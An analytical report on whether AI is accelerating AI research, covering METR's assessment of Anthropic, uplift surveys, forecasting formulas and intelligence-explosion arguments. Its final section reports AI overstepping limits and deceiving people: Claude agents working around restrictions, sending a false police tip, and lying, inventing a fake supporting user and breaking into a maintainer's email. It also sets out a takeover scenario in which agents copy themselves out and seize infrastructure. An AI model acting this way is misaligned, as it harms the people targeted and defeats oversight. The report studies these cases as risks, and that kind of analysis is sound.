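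Anthropic had privately reached a similar estimate. In a document published in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

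The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of the pace as a warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

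### What the assessment leaves uncertain

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. It redacted important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend, but they cannot verify the 80% figure. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

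METR is fairly, though not perfectly, independent of AI companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment from these companies, though they give it access to their models. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict checked this member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

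The AECI also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, such as passing a software test. If AI improves faster at such tasks than at deciding what to research or running a company, the index will overstate progress towards AI that can do everything. But it could also miss progress, because its tests are becoming too easy for the best models. Public models' capabilities relevant to AI R&D are likewise "getting harder to measure", according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published in November.

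The new trend rests on a single year and a few models. Some of these may be hardly independent, because dprkay noticed that two internal models share dates with public ones and suspects that each pair is two versions of the same model. The estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest internal models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

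Even with perfect data, "twice as fast" assumes that going from 150 to 160 on the index is as much progress as going from 130 to 140, which may not be true. Progress at Anthropic probably sped up, since even METR's lowest estimate is above one. The evidence that the pace doubled is weaker, and the evidence for AI's 80% share is weaker still.

### Why people overestimate how much AI helps them

The best way to measure labour uplift is a randomised trial. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and gave them 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether the programmers could use AI. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

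That result is weak evidence about current AI, which is far better. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, suggests that some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools. Such trials give the strongest kind of evidence, but Kwa (2026) notes that METR could no longer run one because AI has become so useful that developers strongly prefer to work with it.

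Surveys are easier to run. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, but multiplied the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2. These can both be true, because someone who uses AI to write a program in one hour instead of three has worked three times as fast, but gains little if the program was never worth three hours. Kwa, for example, has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one check.

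The same respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The randomised trial found that AI was slowing programmers down at about that time. The trial studied different people doing different work, but the comparison suggests that the respondents' estimates for 2026 may also be too high.

Counting lines of code has a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to convert the eightfold increase into labour uplift. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code multiplies their output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But programmers in the 2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for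 a task when they could use AI. Correcting for the extra lines lowers the uplift to about two. Kwa's central estimate was roughly 2.5, and he warned that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

In a company survey in March 2026, the median Anthropic employee reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a labour uplift of four, the company would do just as well without AI if every technical employee had four hours for each hour that passes, with no loss of energy, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought an uplift that large was very unlikely. Respondents probably think of the tasks AI helps with most and overlook other work, such as meetings.

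Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic used one to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found the survey weak evidence because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and leading framing, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Sceptics outside the companies have been wrong too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

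### Why doubling researchers' output does not double progress

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. Suppose a team has enough computing power for ten large experiments a week. If AI lets them think and write code twice as fast, they can prepare twenty, but they can still run only ten. They will choose the best ten and analyse the results better, so they will learn more, but not twice as much.

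Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt to describe this:

research speed = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

The formula expresses labour and computing power as multiples of what the team had before. With twice the labour and the same computing power, research speed rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The exponents are guesses, but any formula in which both inputs matter gives a similar pattern.

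| Labour uplift | Research speed, with the same computing power |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.46 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 |

But models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year. Suppose algorithms accounted for 60% of past progress and larger training runs for 40%. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. According to the formula, that would require a labour uplift of about six.

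Cotra similarly calculated an uplift of four to nine for Anthropic. She raised this to perhaps ten because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to maintain the new pace. She noted that this agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about twelve. But such reports have usually been too high, so the agreement supports her estimate less than it seems to.

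An uplift of ten in October is also four times Kwa's estimate for the spring. Anthropic's models improved a lot in between, but a fourfold increase in about half a year would be remarkable. More likely, at least one assumption is wrong. For example, AI may account for less than 80% of the acceleration, or computing power may limit research less than the formula suggests.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, which avoids some of the problems with self-reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of computing power cuts research speed to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, which implies that the agents speed up research by a factor of about 1.2. Losing 40% of labour cuts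 it to 76%, which implies a factor of about 1.3. Both numbers are far below what METR's assessment implies for Anthropic. The trade was hypothetical, and some researchers may have imagined falling back on slightly older agents instead of none, which would make the best ones seem less valuable. Still, people seem to give much lower estimates when asked what they would give up for the agents.

### How much research AI can do alone

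If AI is speeding up research, it should be completing more research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) tracks this for tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. For each task, OpenAI estimated how long a person would have taken and whether the agent finished it without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
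|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures come from real work, which makes them more relevant than an artificial test, but the researchers choose what to delegate. If they have learned which tasks agents do well, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. If they have started delegating harder tasks, the figures will understate the improvement. OpenAI gave a similar warning. The figures also leave out the time people spend finding out which half of the work failed.

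In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier document with the same main title, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that the overall pace of progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

One possible bottleneck is judgment about which experiments to run. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. Choosing experiments better would partly make up for scarce computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, making each experiment twice as informative speeds up research by about 37%, the same as doubling the computing power.

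METR found no highly significant, unaided AI contributions to model training at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, however, researchers there described "signs of life" which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

### What a repeat in 2027 should show

The strongest case for a one-off change in late 2025 comes from OpenAI's history. After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credits coding agents for that acceleration, because they were not yet good enough to cause it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

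Another possibility is that much of the change came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the earlier trend when Anthropic introduced it in April 2026. dprkay found that the data fit quite well if Mythos caused a jump and progress after it was about 1.6 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz argues that unreleased models rule out a jump with no acceleration, and METR also rejected that explanation. But a jump with a milder acceleration remains plausible.

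These explanations predict different results if METR repeats its measurement in October 2027. The numbers below are based on an old rate of 15 points a year and a recent rate of 29.

| Explanation | Gain in AECI, October 2026 to October 2027 | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump in late 2025 or early 2026 | About 15 points | New models fall back to the old rate of improvement |
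| A single, lasting increase in the rate | About 29 points | OpenAI's rate stays roughly constant too |
| AI speeds up AI research more and more | Well above 29, or 58 if the pace doubles again | The second half of the year is faster than the first, and OpenAI speeds up a second time |

A second acceleration at OpenAI would be especially informative because the company had already benefited from reasoning models, so their late adoption could not explain it. OpenAI's November document includes its own version of the capability index, which would make the acceleration easier to see. The figure of 1.4 for all developers should also rise, because most of them have access to capable coding agents.

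Repeating the estimate once might not settle whether the pace is still rising. If the next estimate is 33 points a year, with an error of the same proportion as the last one, the true rate could be between about 26 and 49. That would rule out a return to 15, but the pace could have stayed constant or grown by half. Epoch AI has tested for acceleration by fitting several shapes to the scores, including a straight line, lines with a break, and curves that steepen continuously. A second year of data would be most useful for distinguishing a single break from a curve, since the two look almost the same shortly after the pace first rises.

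METR would also need harder tests, because scores near the maximum would make a real acceleration appear to have stopped. It would need to check again that training compute had not grown faster than usual, and to account for Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks. At the recent rate, six weeks of progress adds about 3 points, so the delay could hide a small acceleration but not a second doubling.

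A steady gain of 29 points would count against forecasts that depend on accelerating progress, but it would not show that AI had stopped helping, because AI may have to help more each year to keep the pace constant as easy ideas run out. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling through extra labour already refutes the view that limited computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but that computing power could still become a limit later. If it does, the success rates of OpenAI's agents could keep rising through 2027 while the capability index rises no faster than in 2026.

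## Extrapolating to a date for superhuman AI

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. To turn that rate into a date, forecasters also have to estimate how much more AI must improve to reach the level they care about, and whether the rate will change. Modest disagreements about either can move the date by years.

### A formula for the date of an Automated Coder

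The simplest calculation that the AI Futures Project uses is about coding. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues assumed that this gain grows exponentially, which means it always takes the same time to double. The wait for an Automated Coder is then

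months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target − 1) / (current − 1)]

where the logarithm counts the doublings still needed. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

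Other plausible inputs give very different dates, counted here from mid-August 2026:

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | March 2030 |

The uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in the spring, and the 1.2 is the top of METR's range from a study of developers. METR thought this range was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo chose 2 after also considering Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covered all research work and not just coding.

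An error in the doubling time changes the wait in proportion, while an error in the target matters much less. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. The date is most sensitive to the current uplift when that uplift is close to 1. An uplift of 1.2 is twice the gain of 1.1, so the difference between them changes the date by one doubling time, which is five months.

The doubling time is also the hardest input to measure. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of the rise, had arrived ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was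 slower.

If employees always reported three times the true gain, the formula's date would be only five or six months too early. The doubling time would still be right, but the starting point would be too high by 1.6 doublings of 3.5 months each. Exaggeration that grew over time would cause a larger error, because it would make the doubling time itself look too short.

### The AI Futures Model

An Automated Coder is not yet superhuman at research, let alone at everything. To estimate when AI would reach those levels, the group uses a computer simulation called the AI Futures Model, which has three stages.

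1. *Automating coding.* The model adds up the work of human programmers and AI agents. As AI improves, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The last few tasks matter a great deal. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the uplift would be 20, and it could go no higher until AI took over some of the remaining 5%.
2. *Automating research judgement*, which researchers call "taste". This is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. In the authors' median estimates, a top researcher's judgement is worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. AI climbs this human scale as it becomes more capable, and once it has the judgement of the best research teams as well as full command of coding, it is a Superhuman AI Researcher.
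3. *Feedback.* Faster coding and better judgement let a company learn more from its experiments. Its next model is then better, does more of the research, and speeds up the model after that.

The forecasters choose a range for each input instead of a single value. They run the simulation many times with different values from those ranges, and the results form a probability distribution over dates.

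Some of the model's inputs have little evidence behind them. For example, it extrapolates research judgement far beyond the human range. If every three standard deviations multiply the value of a researcher's choices by four, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments 64 times as valuable as the median researcher's. No researcher that good has ever existed, so nobody can check whether experiments that valuable are possible.

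The model also omits factors that would shift its dates in different directions. It treats training data as improving in step with algorithms, and Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would make the dates somewhat later. It ignores that AI may speed up the design and production of chips, which would make the later stages faster. It also originally ignored that a better algorithm has no effect on an AI's abilities until someone trains an AI with it, which made the feedback too quick. The group corrected this in August.

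### When gains speed up and when they fade

Once AI does all the research, two forces oppose each other. Better software supplies more AI labour, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the standard equation for this contest. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If the amount of computing power stays constant, then

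rate of increase of *A* = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, and lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas run out.

In this equation, gains speed up if λ is greater than β. A lasting doubling of research effort eventually yields λ/β doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI labour available for research. When λ/β is above one, each round of gains is therefore bigger than the last. When it is below one, progress slows down unless the company adds people or chips.

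The following rates are invented, but they show how much turns on a small difference:

| λ | β | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 115% | 81 months |

Taken literally, the top row leads to infinite efficiency after 31 months. Hardly anyone believes that would happen. The usual reason is that everything has limits, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds another. AI can improve itself only as often as it can complete a loop of research, training and testing, so unless the time per loop shrinks towards zero, growth can be extremely fast but never infinite. This limit is little comfort, because if each loop took a month and doubled efficiency,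 efficiency would still be 4,096 times higher after a year.

Nobody has measured λ and β for fully automated research, so forecasters have to infer the strength of the feedback from a period in which people still do much of the work. Davidson, who studies these feedback loops at the research organisation Forethought, split the loop into three links and asked what METR's assessment implies for each. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed. He only slightly changed his views on how far extra labour can replace computing power and how much progress a given research effort produces. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but writes that it "could still go either way".

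Even if the feedback is too weak for an explosion, automating AI research would still make progress much faster than before. The pace would then keep rising only if the feedback were strong enough.

### The November 2026 forecasts

When Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts on 10 November, they estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Main evidence | Date |
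|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | AI has sped up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement | Recent pace of progress on tests | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the capability index | Capability index, and in one version staff reports | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | Assumes that gains speed up without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
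| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does | A graph that Anthropic published | Late 2027 |
| Extend labour uplift | Staff reports | Mid-2028 |

Based on these results and other evidence, the paper's overall forecast is that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably be developed in 2027, with a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

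The six methods share evidence, so their similar dates don't count as six independent estimates. The 1.7 in the top row comes from METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up and its measurement of the pace, which is based on Anthropic's capability index. The next two rows also use the pace of progress or the index. The last row and one version of the third row both use the staff reports. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if the feedback is strong enough, and whether it is strong enough is disputed. That leaves roughly three bodies of evidence, all from Anthropic: the test scores, the staff reports and the automation graph.

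Benjamin Todd extended the same graph to "Claude leading internal research by mid-2027" and nearly full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quoted this in support of METR's findings, as if it were separate confirmation. Todd's forecast agrees with the late-2027 date in the table because it uses the same data.

Kokotajlo had drawn confidence from a similar agreement in August. He had estimated the arrival date of an Automated Coder in three ways, from coding uplift, METR's time horizon and company revenue, and got nearly the same answer each time. He had chosen the inputs before seeing the results, but he chose all of them himself. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

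The earliest date in the table has the least public evidence behind it. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the forecasts from 凤凰网, points out that the 1.7 figure depends mostly on material that Anthropic redacted.

That date also comes from an unusual selection of simulations. The authors kept their old model and discarded every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. Very few runs remained, and in a typical one, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September. If AI reached that speedup some other way, for instance by being excellent at coding but still poor at judgement, the remaining runs do not match reality.

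Also requiring the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May made the dates later, because the May and November figures together determine the growth rate. If the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November and keeps growing at that rate, progress in November 2027 will be 9.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the speed-up in May was 1.4, the same calculation gives only 3.1 times. Nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.2 from 1.4. Mowshowitz says more generally that "small changes in how fast things accelerate" can greatly change when things happen. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

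The forecast from research judgement is more robust in one respect, since it assumes only that the recent pace continues. It would hold even if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration came from a new kind of training and not from AI doing research. If the pace dropped back to its old rate, about half as fast, the remaining eight to ten months would become 16 to 20, and the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in the spring or summer of 2028. So even if the acceleration is an illusion, a sceptic who expects no Superhuman AI Researcher before 2030 also has to argue that AI is much further from top-level research judgement than the forecast implies.

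The evidence on that distance is mixed. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 had equalled human experts' research judgement, but only on tasks with checkable answers. However, AI has not made highly significant, unaided contributions to model training at Anthropic, which suggests a greater distance.

### Cotra's extrapolation

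Cotra reached an even earlier date with a shorter argument. She estimated that Anthropic's researchers have a labour uplift of about ten, which better models should increase. She concluded that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", or by November 2027.

A toy version of the argument shows how much the date depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. Progress here is measured in *old years*, where one old year is the amount AI improved in a year before the acceleration. Anthropic's models have recently made about two old years of progress in twelve months, double the earlier pace. If the pace keeps doubling with every two old years of progress, and superintelligence is eight old years away, it arrives in 16 months, around March 2028. If the pace doubles only every four old years, it takes 26 months, and if the pace stays constant,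 it takes four years.

Even in the fastest of these versions, superintelligence arrives within a year only if it was no more than about three and a half years away at the old pace. Cotra's date could still be right, but an observed doubling of the pace is not enough to establish it. She herself calls the extrapolation naive. Easy ideas would also run out faster, which she allowed for when estimating the uplift, and this makes the extrapolation less likely to hold.

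### Too few chips for experiments

The most common technical objection to an intelligence explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI can't produce more chips just by writing code. Davidson thinks METR's assessment counts against the extreme form of this view, in which extra labour barely helps. He finds a moderate form more plausible, in which computing power eventually limits progress to several times today's pace.

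Present data can hardly test this. In Greenblatt's rough formula, research speed equals labour uplift to the power 0.55 when computing power is constant, so it has no upper limit. In a simple alternative model, researchers spend 80% of a project on work that AI speeds up and 20% waiting for experiments that it can't speed up, so the project can never go more than five times as fast, however good AI becomes.

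| Labour uplift | Research speed, Greenblatt's formula | Research speed with a cap of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 5.0 |

The two formulas give nearly the same speed at an uplift of ten, about the highest anyone has suggested for October 2026. They diverge only once AI has automated most research. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but be wrong about what happens afterward.

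Those who doubt the cap reply that better judgement gets more out of each experiment, and that companies could move computing power from customers to research. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts the second claim. He suspects that companies preparing to go public can't keep spending the same proportion of their growing computing power on their own research.

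Davidson adds that some algorithms may work only in very large models, in which case researchers could not discover them by running many small experiments. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the coming year but was not confident.

In July, two METR researchers listed other reasons an acceleration might fade, including a shortage of data or of computing power to run finished models. AI might also become good at research and development without becoming as good at anything else. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration" (METR, 2026). They had examined these questions with seven economists, so the lack of a decisive objection carries some weight. But they called their estimates of the model's inputs very loose, and being unable to rule out such an acceleration does not show that it is likely.

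### Diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam, who had predicted the steep fall in the price of solar power, made the strongest numerical case against an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026) calculated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger "to sustain itself, let alone run away".

The strength of the feedback loop can be understood as the share of each improvement that comes back as further improvement. A self-sustaining loop returns 100%, so a loop a fifth as strong returns 20%. An initial gain of 1 then leads to another 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. In that case, AI that improves AI would add a useful 25% to progress but would not make progress accelerate indefinitely.

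Naam published this on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR's assessment. His claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. His general point about diminishing returns still stands, because the pace can double while the loop remains too weak to sustain itself. But the new evidence should reduce the factor of 5–10, and by a lot if METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

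Companies now run thousands of agents at once, but Lambert objects that each additional agent contributes less, as happens with people. In the feedback equation, this means a low λ. He also thinks that observers confuse the large and fairly predictable gain from running more agents with a self-improvement loop that grows stronger by itself. If most of the recent speed-up came from running more agents, it will level off when companies run short of chips.

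He expects AI mainly to sustain progress as each step becomes exponentially more expensive. But he is very unsure whether the companies have already made alarming, unpublished breakthroughs. He said that foundational breakthroughs based on imagination would change his mind.

### Learning on the job

Current models don't learn from experience as an employee does. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week has usually stopped making it by the third month, while a model often needs the same explanation again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for more than a year that this weakness keeps AI from automating ordinary jobs, but he has changed his mind about timelines and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

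Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. However, he argues that AI only needs to be good at AI research, not every job, to improve itself. He thinks such an AI could make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and would work out how to learn on the job in the process.

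This answers the claim that an AI must do ordinary jobs before it can take over AI research, but it doesn't show that an AI can do research without learning on the job. A researcher who has spent two years on a problem knows which approaches have failed and why, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. Charlie O'Neill, an AI researcher who took part in another of Patel's podcasts, pointed to a similar bottleneck in absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next. According to a summary that Lambert had an AI model prepare, O'Neill expected AI to take five to ten years to make researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it would take about two.

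Within two months of that summary, Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers already had an uplift of about ten. Either progress was much faster than both men had forecast, or they meant something more demanding than the number Cotra calculated. Her figure is inferred from a chain of assumptions, so it is too early to say that their forecasts were wrong.

### Tasks without clear answers

AI improves fastest where a computer can check its work. In a reply to Patel on X, Cindy Wu argued that this makes AI research much harder to automate than he supposes. Someone first has to turn a vague aim into a score that an AI can't raise by cheating, and she considers this most of the work of building general AI.

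Patel answered that AI research already has good metrics. In pretraining, developers measure how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. They could also test how fast a model learns an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that researchers invent to improve one metric often improve many others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation, and reasoning models first succeeded on school mathematics and simple code.

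Patel also paid for a study of progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026, which he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. Improvements in data explained more of the progress than improvements in model design. In the public datasets they examined, most of the gains came from better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. Since machine-learning researchers can develop these methods without being experts in anything else, Patel concludes that AI could too.

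The study covers only pretraining. Much recent progress has come from later training, in which models practise tasks, and Wu's problem of defining success remains for those tasks. Lambert accepts that current methods solve problems that people know how to state, but doubts that the ability carries over to harder problems that are only partly checkable. He considers mathematics an exception. Patel's own example is evidence against his position. Scores on checkable tasks rose enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-6, but he still can't hand over his video editing.

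### Slowing revenue growth

Revenue provides a check on test scores, because customers pay for what AI does for them. In August, Lifland and colleagues used revenue to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. They found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected this growth to slow soon, and their median estimate was five- to sevenfold a year.

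The date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Suppose an Automated Coder would exist by the time revenue had risen tenfold from its present level. That would take 14 months if revenue grew sevenfold each year, 17 months if it grew fivefold, and 40 months if it doubled.

A sceptic can also compare revenue with the acceleration. If revenue still grew tenfold for every 15 points on the index, Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year would mean its revenue was growing about 86-fold a year. No leading AI company has come near that. One explanation is that the index increasingly exaggerates how useful new models are. Another is that revenue lags because the company has not yet released its best models and a shortage of chips limits how much it can sell. The authors warned that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

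Slower revenue growth would also matter more directly, because revenue helps pay for chips. Companies order chips and build data centres well in advance, so a slowdown that began in late 2026 would do little to limit experiments in 2027. If a Superhuman AI Researcher had not arrived by 2028, the slowdown would do more to delay it.

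## From superhuman AI to takeover or extinction

Even if AI better than people at nearly all mental work exists before 2030, a takeover by the end of 2030 would still require the remaining steps, from AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend to AI keeping control permanently. Extinction would also require everyone to die. Incidents and tests in 2026 gave direct evidence about the early steps, but the case for the later ones still rests mostly on argument.

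### Christiano's account of losing control

Christiano described to Patel a danger that begins with an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, during which the company at some point loses control of what it is producing. He doubts that companies' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to show when this is happening. In the rest of his account, as Häggström (2026) summarised it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a rogue group of agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of superhuman copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government.

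Weak security makes this harder to prevent. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and gained enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company stopped because its AI looked dangerous, a foreign rival could steal the AI and carry on. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. Constantin reported that he admitted few people share this view.

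The account predates the evidence for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observed that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano (2023) had also given a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* more than three years before the podcast. The account deserves some credit because events it describes began to happen in 2026, when AI agents broke out of a company's test systems, but only its early stages have occurred so far.

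### Aims that nobody intended

Developers can't write an aim directly into a model, so they reward outputs they like, and training makes similar outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent, people rate a model's answers. When the truth is welcome, a model that tells the truth and one that tells people what they want to hear get equally good ratings, so the ratings alone can't fully determine which one the developer gets. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton made the same distinction at the Hinton Lectures, between producing answers people like and pursuing the goals they intended.

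One of the largest disagreements in the subject is over how likely training is to go wrong in this way. Bensinger and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals. Lifland is much less sure, and is "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. In *AI 2027*, the AI first learns to flatter people because flattery earns reward, then develops unwanted drives that the company only partly trains out, and finally starts to deceive people deliberately. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular goal it chose for the AI. Asked how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned at all, he said this was probably just their median view when they started.

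The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than a scenario. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) described a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam.

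A more elaborate case occurred in July during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Field's report of Christiano's lecture, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent lied, invented a supportive user to add social pressure, and broke into the maintainer's email.

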